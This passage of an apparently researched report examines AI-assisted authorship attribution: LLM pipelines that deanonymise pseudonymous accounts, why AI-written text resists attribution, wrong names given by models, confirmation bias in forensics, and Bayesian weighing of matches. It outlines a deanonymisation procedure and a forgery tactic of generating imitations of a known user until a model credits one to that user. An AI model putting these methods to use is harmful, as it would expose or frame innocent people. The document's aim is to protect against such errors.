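1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and lists the details that might identify them, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software converts the list into numbers and finds the most similar profiles in a database.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the leading candidates with the original and picks one or none.
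4. **Calibrate.** The system scores each match and withholds those below a threshold, which the researchers set according to how many wrong names they will accept.

This procedure searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45% of those people when its threshold was set so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

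These results probably overstate what an investigator could do with a harmful text. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles they tested were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The procedure also used a person's posting history, whereas the school has one story. In a test that matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, the system identified 48% of people whose two sets of posts had ten or more films in common, but 3% of those with only one in common.

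The search can also miss the author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an agent list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The real author was on the list for only 1.2% of the articles, and for 21% when the list had 100 names. With a database of journalists and their work prepared in advance, a list of 20 included the author 78% of the time. The agent used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and current agents are much better at searching. But no agent will find a matching profile for an author who has never published under their own name.

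### When an AI wrote the words

The results so far are for text people wrote themselves. AI-generated text is much harder to trace to a person, as Desai and colleagues found with 1,559 recent journal reviews. The reviews were signed, so the researchers knew who was responsible for each one. They removed the names and used the detector Pangram to separate the human-written reviews from the AI-written ones. The table shows how often three of the models named the right reviewer.

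| Pangram's label | Reviews | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 571 | 45.4% | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Mixed | 218 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| AI | 770 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

None of the six models tested named the reviewer of more than 4% of the AI-labelled reviews, and the weakest named about 1%. The AI's wording may not explain the whole drop, since reviewers who let a chatbot write for them may also be less well known. But Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2.0% of the time, the same rate as when the researchers gave it only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, without the review, for reviews that Pangram had not labelled as AI.

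The style of a generated text comes largely from the model, which is how other models could distinguish Claude's writing from GPT's. The person who asked for the text may write only a one-line request, and the chatbot generates nearly all the words.

Editing an AI draft restores only some of the person's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to do personal writing such as wedding vows and apologies. For some tasks the participants wrote alone, and for others they gave a model their notes and edited its draft to sound like themselves. The researchers found no sign that the model had picked up each person's style from the notes. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but they remained closer to the model's. The edited drafts were also more like other participants' edited drafts than like anything the same person had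 written alone. An investigator who compared an edited AI text with each suspect's unaided writing could therefore easily pick the wrong suspect. The participants thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did.

When a person writes something first and then has an AI reword it, more clues to the writer's identity survive. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy in attributing a set of private reviews fell from 41% to about 16%. But for 34 short stories by authors it described as very familiar, it named the right author for 32 before the rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards, because the plots and themes remained.

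When a text is fully AI-generated, its topic and context are usually the only clues to who was behind it. The abusive story might use the teacher's nickname and mention a fire drill that happened on Tuesday. Those details would help rule out a stranger, but they wouldn't show which student was responsible, because everyone in the class knows the nickname and was there for the drill.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) shows how little a topic helps to identify an author when all the suspects share it. The researchers gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, and asked how likely each one was. They checked whether the real author was in the smallest group of candidates who together held at least half of the probability. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the group included the real author 84% of the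 time and averaged about 1.8 people. When the other four were the closest experts the researchers could find, the group included the real author only about 51% of the time, even though it averaged about 2.8 people. Random groups of that average size would include the author about 56% of the time.

With a looser choice of experts, the model did better than chance, ranking the real author first for 42% of papers. Human researchers did so for 11%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so their result is a poor baseline.

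Investigators may do better with text the suspect typed unaided, such as the prompt in a company's log, the caption on the post or a message sent with the file. This text is usually short, though, which makes it hard to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the right author for only four of the 29 stories under 500 words, compared with 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words.

### Who gets named by mistake

A model that identifies writers from memory can name only people it has learned about. If the real author is not among them, any name it gives will be wrong, and will probably belong to someone who has published a lot on the same subject. Suppose a pupil gets a chatbot to write an attack on their head teacher, and a local newspaper columnist has written 200 pieces about the school, many of them critical. The columnist may be the only person the model associates with the school, and so the person it is most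 likely to name.

Models are much better at naming famous authors. Fable 5.2 named the correct author for every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but for only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. Accuracy can also differ between equally famous authors. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to name the sources of quotations from authors matched for fame. The best models were right only about a quarter of the time, and all 11 were more accurate for White authors, especially White men. The study did not examine whom the models credited when they were wrong. The models were older and had their reasoning switched off or set low, so newer models may do better.

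A model that is highly accurate on texts by famous writers can still be unreliable when it names one, because it may give the same name to texts by people who were not in its training data. Similarly, a text credited to Claude may have been written by Kimi.

The wording of the question affects how many innocent people a model names. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 public reviews with two prompts. When asked simply who wrote the text, it gave 294 names, of which 128 were right. With the longer prompt from the main tests, which required a best answer, it gave 442 names, of which 134 were right, only six more than before. The software also mattered. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the simple question produced just 64 names, 47 of them right. Many of the model's refusals there mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person.

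Giving the model a list of suspects raises its accuracy, but the list may leave out the author. For 2,000 of the conference reviews, the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the names on the public list of reviewers and told it that the author must be one of them. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. But reviewers who had opted out of the public list wrote about 16% of these reviews, so for those reviews every name the model could choose was wrong.

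Asking the same question again can expose some of the bad guesses. Fable 5.2 tried five times to name the author of each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the usernames it gave often changed. It was wrong all five times on 784 comments, and for 690 of those it gave at least two different usernames. An investigator who asked only once would not have seen that the answer could change.

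The model's answers were far more stable when it was familiar with the writer. The researchers had separately asked it to rate how well it knew each username. It was right in all five runs for 92.7% of the 96 comments by the users it knew best, but for only one of the 281 comments by users it did not know at all.

A model can give the same wrong name every time. Fable 5.2 gave the same username in all five runs for 404 comments, and that username was wrong for 94 of them (23%). If a comment resembles the work of some prolific user, the resemblance will influence the model's answer in every run. An investigator should therefore discard a name that changes between runs, but should not treat a consistent name as confirmed. A model's stated confidence in a name has the same weakness if it rests on the same resemblance.

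### Imitating a known writer

The mistakes described so far are accidents, but someone could also cause one deliberately by having a model imitate another person's style. This would have been difficult in 2025, at least with ordinary people's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models of the time struggled to reproduce everyday authors' styles from a few samples, especially in informal writing.

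Models can now imitate some people without any samples of their writing in the prompt. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each account. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. The table shows how often it credited at least one of the two imitations to the account it had imitated.

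| Accounts | Number | Credited with an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the model, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Known to the model, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Identified, but not well known to the model | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it may have been recognising its own version of the user's style. The imitations might fool another model less often, and the researchers did not test them on human readers. But a forger needs only one imitation to work. They could generate 50 threats in a known user's style, ask a model who wrote each one, and post a threat that it attributed to that user. If investigators then used the same model, they would probably get the same answer.

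The people most exposed to this trick are those whose genuine writing the model recognises best. Its accuracy on their writing makes a match look convincing, but that accuracy was measured in tests where nobody was trying to frame them. An ordinary pupil with no public writing is fairly safe from this trick, though a forger with the pupil's essays could give those to a model instead.

If a text reads exactly like a well-known person's writing, investigators should check for forgery before they accuse that person. They can start by testing whether an AI wrote it. A positive result makes the style much weaker evidence, since anyone could have requested the imitation. If a watermark or other evidence points to a company's service, its logs may contain a request to write in that person's voice. The account that made the request would be a far better lead than the style.

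## Keep expectations from shaping the finding

Once a log, a watermark or an AI model has produced a name, investigators examine later evidence expecting it to point to that person. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that fit what one already expects. Honest and careful people show it too, including fingerprint examiners with decades of experience. The best-documented case involving fingerprint examiners began, like many attribution inquiries, with a search of a large database.

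### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The bureau's computer compared it with prints from tens of millions of people and returned the 20 closest. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, was fourth on the list. One FBI examiner declared a match, a second verified it, and their unit chief agreed.

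The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The US Justice Department's inspector general explained the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's, with as many as ten points that seemed to correspond. After finding those, the examiners began to see more in the murky parts of the crime-scene print, and they took these extra features from Mayfield's print. If his print had a clear ridge ending at some spot, they saw one at the same spot in the crime-scene print. The inspector general called this circular reasoning. Each added feature made the match look stronger, although nobody would have seen it in the crime-scene print alone.

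The examiners also explained away the upper left part of the crime-scene print, which did not fit Mayfield's finger at all, by deciding that it came from a separate touch.

When they made the match, the examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim, or that he had represented a man convicted in a terrorism case in a separate dispute over child custody. The inspector general concluded that learning these things later probably made them less willing to reconsider. The Spanish police gave them good reason to reconsider on 13 April, when they reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue for the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on the same day that the Spanish police named Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody. The government later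 apologised and paid him $2 million.

Four experts agreed on the wrong man, but the last three knew what the first had concluded, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Experiments on fingerprint and DNA examiners

Researchers used the Mayfield error to mislead other examiners in an experiment. For *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some unknown time in the following year. A colleague handed each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. It was really a pair that the same examiner had declared a match in casework five years earlier. The colleague asked them to ignore the story and judge the prints.

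Only one examiner still called it a match. Three now said the prints came from different people, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Examiners sometimes change their minds without hearing a story. When researchers gave 72 American examiners the same prints again after about seven months, the examiners repeated 89% of their earlier matches. At that rate, the probability that at least four of five examiners would change their minds is less than one in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation even for such a small group. But the story pushed the five examiners away from a correct match, so that experiment did not show them accusing an innocent person.

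Dror and Charlton ran a second test the same year with six examiners, who judged 48 pairs they had seen before. For half of the pairs, the researchers added information such as a confession, which implies a match, or an alibi, which implies the opposite. The examiners changed four of those 24 judgments (17%) and two of the 24 made without added information. A difference of two judgments is weak evidence on its own.

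Even DNA analysts have to use judgment when a sample contains DNA from several people. *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) examines a mixture from a rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the men involved had accepted a plea bargain and testified against Kerry Robinson. Under Georgia law, the prosecution needed evidence to corroborate his testimony. Two state analysts who knew this concluded that they could not exclude Robinson as a contributor to the mixture, and a jury convicted him.

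Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another government laboratory and told them nothing about the case. Twelve excluded Robinson, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. Robinson left prison in 2020, after almost 18 years, when a new analysis of the DNA supported his innocence. The comparison shows that the result depended on who read the data, and that most analysts who knew nothing of the testimony would have helped the defence. It was not a controlled experiment, because the two groups worked in different laboratories and the researchers had picked a disputed case.

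Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) brought such studies together in *The Forensic Confirmation Bias*. They use the term for all the ways beliefs, motives and circumstances affect how people collect, perceive and interpret evidence in a criminal case. Bias in collecting evidence matters as much as bias in perceiving it, because an investigator who is sure of the answer may never request the record that would disprove it.

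### When a ranked name comes first

Like the FBI's computer, attribution tools often return a ranked list. The ranking can influence a person who then checks the list by eye. Dror and colleagues tested this in 2012 by secretly changing the order of such lists in the daily work of 23 fingerprint examiners. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They sometimes wrongly matched the top print even though the right one was further down. In a tracing inquiry, an investigator could likewise accuse the wrong person on a list that also included the maker.

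Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment on face recognition software, which police use to search photo databases for someone caught on camera. They asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners and compare a surveillance picture of a robber with three faces that the software had supposedly found. Participants rated each face's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7, and could pick one as the robber or reject all three. The researchers had found the faces through reverse image searches, and all three people were presumably innocent.

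In one task each face had a confidence score, and in the other a line of background information. The researchers assigned both at random.

| Random label beside the face | Average resemblance rating | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime took place | 3.22 | 26.2% |
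| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought a face looked but not whom they picked. The criminal record did affect their choice, and more than half of those who picked someone picked the man with the record. Even the alibi of being in prison gave no protection. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

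The two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which may explain why only background information changed the choices. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the background task were Black, while most participants were white. Participants were also inattentive. Only 21 of them made fewer than two mistakes on six simple questions about what they had seen. None was a professional, though that may matter less than it seems, because Stewart and Kukucka cite a finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

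A school that asks a teacher whether an abusive story "sounds like" a certain pupil unintentionally recreates the conditions of the background task, because the teacher knows who was suspended last year. If the school adds that an AI model has already named that pupil, it also recreates the conditions of the score task.

Once investigators have a name, they can also repeat the Mayfield examiners' circular reasoning. Suppose a model names a pupil, and the investigator notices that she overuses the word "literally" in her essays. The investigator then finds the word twice in the story and adds it to the list of similarities, though nobody had marked it as unusual before and half the class may overuse it. Similarly, an investigator who learns that a suspect owns a particular editing app may start to see its effects in the blurred edge of a face in a picture.

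Expectations have less influence on numerical measurements. A program that counts how many bits of a watermark match an account will get the same count whatever the investigator expects. But expectations can still affect which copy of the picture the investigator submits, whether they accept 27 matching bits out of 32 as a match, and whether anyone checks a second account. A company can prevent most of this by setting the threshold and the rules for choosing a copy before it reads the watermark.

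### Arrests that began with a face match

An arrest in Jacksonville, Florida, shows what can happen when investigators rely on the first name they get. On 28 September 2026 the Florida Trib published an investigation into the case of a 38-year-old father, whom it calls Nick. Officers running an undercover operation against child sex offenders had arrested him for soliciting a child online, a crime he did not commit. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that the lead officer relied on face recognition instead of fully investigating. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that the case cost him $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report remained.

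Local prosecutors keep a list of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesman told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on it for offences such as dishonesty, not for mistakes. The lead officer had not been dishonest, so she stayed off the list. People misled by confirmation bias will usually escape this kind of sanction, because they believe what they say.

The police had used face recognition to find a person, not the source of a file. But investigators tracing a fake can also get a name from software that picks the closest match in a large collection, and they face the same temptation to stop investigating once they have it.

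### Counting the same evidence twice

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a 12-year-old girl in Jacksonville Beach. The sheriff's office ran surveillance images through face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a 93% match. Futurism reports that police then showed two witnesses a photo line-up that included Dillon, and both picked him. Officers arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

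The two witnesses' choices largely repeated the software's match. The software had searched for a man who looked like the one on camera, so the witnesses were bound to find that he looked like the man they remembered. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, makes a similar argument: the false match tainted the line-up, and the officers built a case to confirm what the software had returned. These are allegations in a lawsuit that no court has yet decided.

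A subtler version of this problem arose in the Robinson case. The prosecution needed the DNA to corroborate testimony given under a plea bargain, but the analysts who interpreted the DNA already knew about that testimony. If it influenced them, the DNA evidence the jury heard was not independent support for it.

Other people's evidence can also influence witnesses. Hasel and Kassin (2009) staged a theft in front of participants and asked them to pick the thief from a line-up. Two days later they told some of those who had picked someone that a different person in the line-up had confessed, and 61% of these changed their choice to match the confession. A court would then have had both a confession and an eyewitness identification, even though the confession had led to the identification.

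Investigators tracing synthetic content may not notice when a second finding repeats the first. Suppose a platform uses an AI model to compare an anonymous post with its users' writing, and the model names one of them. A linguist then compares the post with that user's writing and agrees that they are alike. The model chose that user out of everyone on the platform because of the likeness, so the linguist was nearly certain to find some. Evidence that the user was online when the post went up would be independent support.

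A second AI tool may add little either. Two detectors trained on similar examples can make the same mistake, as several models did when they attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Models also tend to agree with suggestions in a question, so "Which of these ten pupils, if any, wrote the story?" is a better question than "Did this pupil write the story?".

To catch double counting, investigators can note where each piece of evidence came from and whether the person who produced it knew the suspect's name. In the Dillon case, they would have had to write "chosen because the software found him" beside both identifications.

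### Stopping once a suspect fits

In the Mayfield case the FBI treated the Spanish police's negative result as a disagreement to win. In the Dillon case the police had facts that should have made them start again. According to the ACLU of Florida, the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant where the incident happened, while Dillon lived five hours away and had said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of a licence-plate database did not find his car near the restaurant. The ACLU says the police left all of this out of their application for an arrest warrant. Prosecutors have told Action News Jax, a local television station, about another case in which the sheriff's face recognition helped lead to the wrong suspect. That man, named Richardson, said he spent over 50 days in jail.

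The officers probably never saw these facts as evidence that the culprit was someone else. Once someone believes the software has found the right man, his absence from the licence-plate records looks like a gap in the records, and a witness's claim that a man who lives five hours away is a regular customer looks like a mistake. Each explanation is possible, but an investigator who needs several of them at once should doubt the match.

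If investigators stop looking once they have a suspect, a mistake can become permanent, because the AI company may delete the real maker's conversation while a school questions the wrong pupil. Investigators should therefore ask companies at the start to preserve the records of every plausible account, not only the leading suspect's. Asking for preservation doesn't disclose anything or accuse anyone, and it means investigators may still be able to discover that they first suspected the wrong person.

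### Examine the item before the suspect

The main procedure for preventing circular reasoning is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015. The examiner works from the evidence to the suspect and records each step before learning the next fact. In an inquiry into an abusive story or a fake picture, it could go like this:

1. The examiner studies the item alone and records what it contains, such as the bits read from a watermark, unusual spellings, or signs of editing around a face.
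2. The examiner marks each feature as clear or doubtful and writes down what would count as a match and as a mismatch.
3. The examiner then opens the suspect's material and makes the comparison.
4. If the examiner wants to change the first record, the change goes into a log with the time and the reason, and the original stays as it was.
5. The examiner records a conclusion, and only then sees any score or ranking from a tool. A change of mind at this point also goes into the log.

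Dror and Kukucka later extended the method to decisions that don't involve comparing two items. In the extended version, an examiner considers information in an order that depends on how objective and relevant it is and how likely it is to bias what follows. Stewart and Kukucka mention deepfake image detection as one of its applications.

The log matters because examiners often revise their first reading. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, had 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before and during its comparison with a suspect's print. The examiners had added or deleted features in 90% of the matches they declared. Nearly all of those matches were correct, so a revision doesn't show that an examiner is wrong. In the study's one false match, however, the examiner had added almost all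 of the corresponding features during the comparison. A supervisor could check the log for that pattern. Without a log, the final report doesn't distinguish features the examiner noticed at the start from features taken from the suspect's print.

There is less evidence that sequencing information protects people by itself. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reported that sequencing case information did not prevent contextual bias in assessments of criminal risk, and Kukucka and Quigley-McBride published a reply defending the approach. Sequencing can't make examiners forget a name they already know, and they may still change a sound first judgment after seeing the rest of the information. The log at least records the change, so a reader can ask whether the new information justified it.

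### Blind verification and case managers

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing what the first one concluded. The laboratory has to send some exclusions and inconclusive results along with its matches, because a verifier who receives only matches can guess the first examiner's conclusion. After the Mayfield error, the FBI introduced blind verification for some fingerprint decisions and required examiners to document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

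Knowing someone else's opinion can bias a face recognition decision. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), people decided whether a target was present after learning the decision of a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces, whom the researchers had invented. Participants' accuracy and confidence shifted towards the invented decision. They were faster and more accurate when it was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. People who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. Clearer video made participants more accurate overall, but it did not significantly reduce the bias.

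Even simple tasks need blind checks. In the British case where an officer left a dot out of a username, the mistake would have come to light if a colleague had copied the username from the mother's complaint without seeing the officer's request.

A case manager makes all this workable by talking to the complainant and the police, learning the whole story, and deciding what each examiner receives and when. Firearms examiners at the Netherlands Forensic Institute have used a similar division of work. In a school, the head teacher could act as the case manager and ask a teacher at another school to compare six unsigned pieces of writing with the abusive story. That teacher wouldn't know the pupils, their records or which one the head suspected.

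### Line-ups with known-innocent accounts

If an examiner receives material from only one suspect, every similarity counts against that person. Stewart and Kukucka note that a list of face-recognition candidates has the same problem, because every face on it is a suspect and no choice is obviously wrong. Police line-ups deal with this by putting the suspect among fillers, people the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks a filler has clearly made a mistake.

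The same method works with accounts. The case manager gives the examiner unnamed samples of writing or pictures from the suspect and, say, five other people, and says that the maker may not be among them. An examiner who is guessing will pick the suspect one time in six. An organisation that does this regularly can also estimate its error rate. Suppose examiners picked one of the other five people in 20 of 100 line-ups where the suspect turned out to be innocent. If the suspects resembled the evidence no more than the other people did, the examiners will also have picked about four innocent suspects.

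The fillers should come from the same search that produced the suspect, as the next-closest candidates whom other evidence rules out. In the Dillon case, software had already chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the man on camera, so even though he was innocent, he would stand out among men who merely fitted a general description. For faces, Stewart and Kukucka mention using people who died before the crime. For an AI-generated item, the equivalents are accounts closed before the tool was released, or accounts whose complete logs contain nothing like the item. If the examiner can't tell the suspect from these people, the resemblance can't be used to single anyone out.

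Quigley-McBride and Wells (2018) tested fillers in fingerprint comparisons and found that fillers can help control contextual bias, because they draw some of the mistaken matches that would otherwise implicate an innocent suspect. Their participants were novices, and nobody seems to have tried the method with accounts. Using fillers can also cause examiners to miss true matches, since an examiner with six similar candidates may sensibly decline to choose.

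### Write down the case for someone else

Telling investigators to keep an open mind is unlikely to help much. O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, gave people a mock police file. Those she asked to name a suspect partway through then favoured evidence against that person more than those who had named nobody. The bias largely disappeared when she also asked people to write down why their suspect might be the wrong one. Asking them to list more suspects did not have this effect, perhaps because people can list names without taking any of them seriously.

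Before anyone confronts the suspect, the investigator should therefore write down each fact that casts doubt on the suspect's guilt, what records would exist if someone else had made the item, and who will look for them. If a fake was made at 18:04, the investigator might check whether the suspect was at football practice then, whether the account shows a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, and whether a different account posted an earlier copy. The investigator should start with the checks that could clear the suspect, because they may save an innocent person from an interview or a search.

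The list should stay in the file with its results, including the searches that found nothing. If the police in the Dillon case had written "his car should appear near the restaurant" before they searched the licence-plate database, they would have found it harder to leave the result out.

### Objections from examiners

Some examiners object that context is often relevant. Someone who examines a recording needs to know whether it is the original or a phone's recording of a laptop, and someone who reads a watermark needs to know whether a platform compressed the file. Sequential unmasking lets the case manager supply such facts at the start. The examiner doesn't need to know that the suspect has confessed, has a criminal record or was the first name on another tool's list. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US government, distinguished information that the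 task requires from information that it doesn't.

A confession may make a match more likely, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. But the court will hear the confession anyway, and will count it twice if the examiner has already used it. The investigator or the judge should combine all the evidence, and can only do so properly if each piece arrives separately. Stewart and Kukucka add that an examiner who gets the right answer from irrelevant information has contributed none of the expertise that the court believes it is hearing.

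Others doubt the experiments because the famous studies are small and some larger ones found weaker effects. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint examiners at London's Metropolitan Police the same poor print with a story about either a forgery or a murder. Examiners who read the murder story were more likely to say that it had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told examiners what a previous expert had supposedly decided. The examiners became more cautious and made fewer errors than a control group, while novices were more easily misled. These results suggest that trained examiners often resist irrelevant information, at least when they know that researchers are watching.

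The wider evidence still suggests that expectations can influence examiners. Cooper and Meterko (2019) reviewed 29 studies across 14 forensic fields. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced examiners in nine of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing about an earlier decision influenced them in all four. Small studies with striking results are easier to publish, so the true effects may be weaker than the published ones. The effects are probably strongest for difficult or ambiguous evidence, such as a distorted bite mark or a smudged print. A screenshot of a compressed fake or a 200-word threat is also evidence of this kind.

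There appear to be no published experiments on whether expecting a particular name biases people who trace synthetic content to its maker. The evidence for such bias comes from work on fingerprints, DNA and faces, and applying it to synthetic content is a matter of judgment. It should apply best where a person decides whether two things look or sound alike, and least where a program follows a fixed rule. An AI company could test for the bias with little effort by giving its investigators old cases with known answers and attaching a false name to half of them.

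Until someone does, the time each procedure takes is a fair guide to when to use it. Writing down what an item shows before opening a suspect's files takes a few minutes, and even a school can do it. Using a blind second examiner and a line-up of matched accounts takes days, which makes sense when the result could lead to an arrest or an expulsion. A platform that is only deciding which of 500 reports to read first can do without them.

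## Work out how strong the evidence is

Even if a case manager keeps every finding separate, someone eventually has to combine them. A watermark check, a text-matching program and a linguist may all report a "match", but that can mean anything from near certainty to little better than a guess. An investigator can tell strong matches from weak ones with two numbers and one multiplication.

### From a match to a probability

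The prior probability is how likely a given person was to be the maker before anyone knew the tool's result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if that person is the maker than if someone else is. If a tool matches the true maker 90% of the time and wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, the likelihood ratio of a match is 0.9/0.001 = 900.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

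posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose one of a school's 1,000 pupils made a fake, nothing else points to any of them, and the tool matches it to one girl. Her prior odds of being the maker were 1 to 999, so her posterior odds are 900/999, or about 0.90 to 1. That is a probability of 0.90/1.90, or 47%, so she is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Counting pupils gives the same answer, because if the school ran the tool on everyone, it would expect about one innocent pupil to match, and the maker to match nine times in ten.

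The tool's result means something quite different when the group of possible makers is larger or smaller:

| Who could have made the fake | Prior odds | Odds after a match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pupils who had the source photograph | 1 to 29 | 31 to 1 | 97% |
| 1,000 pupils | 1 to 999 | 0.90 to 1 | 47% |
| A million people | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0009 to 1 | 0.09% |

To set the prior, an investigator can count everyone who could have made the item, then narrow the group with evidence that the tool did not use. For example, the investigator might find that only 30 pupils ever had the photograph.

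The school may also be wrong in thinking that a pupil made the content. If there is an even chance that an outsider made it, the prior probability for each pupil falls to 1 in 2,000, and a match raises it to only 31%.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The company that sells this tool could truthfully say that only one innocent person in 1,000 would match. A head teacher might take that to mean the girl has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent, when the chance is 53%. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability that she would match if she were innocent with the probability that she is innocent if she matches.

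The head teacher's version is wrong because it leaves out the prior, which is the probability that the girl was the maker before anyone ran the tool. It would be about right if that probability had been 50%, and someone who makes the swap has assumed this without noticing.

Experts have made this mistake in court. According to an Open University course, a DNA expert in the rape case of Andrew Deen put the chance of a match at 1 in 3 million, then gave the same figure as the chance that the DNA came from someone else. The judge repeated the mistake, and the Court of Appeal in London quashed the conviction in 1993. According to Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?*, the ruling led lawyers to look more closely at other DNA cases, and courts overturned further convictions.

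The same court explained the right reasoning in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, decided in July 1996. If one man in a million has the DNA profile found in a crime stain, about 26 men in the United Kingdom have it. If the defendant has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, one of the other 25 probably left the stain. If separate evidence places him near the crime, it would be a remarkable coincidence for another of the 26 to have been there. The court suggested that a judge should tell jurors roughly how many men in the area could have left the stain, say four or five, and that the defendant is one of them. The jurors then decide, on all the evidence, whether they are sure it was him.

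The opposite mistake is to dismiss a match because other people would match too. In the school, the match raised the probability that the girl was guilty from 0.1% to 47%, so a modest amount of independent evidence could settle the matter either way.

Judges have been less willing to let juries use this calculation. In *Regina v Adams*, an earlier 1996 appeal by a different Adams, the defendant's DNA matched, but the victim had not picked him out and he did not fit her description. The Court of Appeal doubted that twelve jurors who disagreed about each piece of evidence could combine their views in one formula. That is a fair objection to giving a jury a formula, but an investigator can try several priors and see whether the conclusion holds. In the school case, reasonable priors gave results from 31% to 97%, so the school should find out who had the photograph before it does anything else.

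### When the maker may not be on the list

When the maker may be missing from the list, fewer of the names that a search gives will be right. Lermen and colleagues, who matched anonymous accounts to named people, give a formula for precision, the share of the names a system gives that are right:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

- π is the share of searches in which the right person is on the list.
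- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those searches in which the system names the right person.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same searches in which it names the wrong one.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of the remaining searches, where the right person is missing, in which it names anybody at all.

Take a TPR of 0.45, an FMR of 0.005 and an FPIR of 0.01. The table shows what happens in 10,000 searches.

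| π | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 0.45 | about 100 | 0.4% |

The TPR and FMR are close to what the researchers found when they searched for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people. The FPIR is only an illustration, because everyone in that test had an account to find. A reader who saw "99% precision" in the results could easily misapply it to a harmful post whose author might be anyone, for which π could be tiny.

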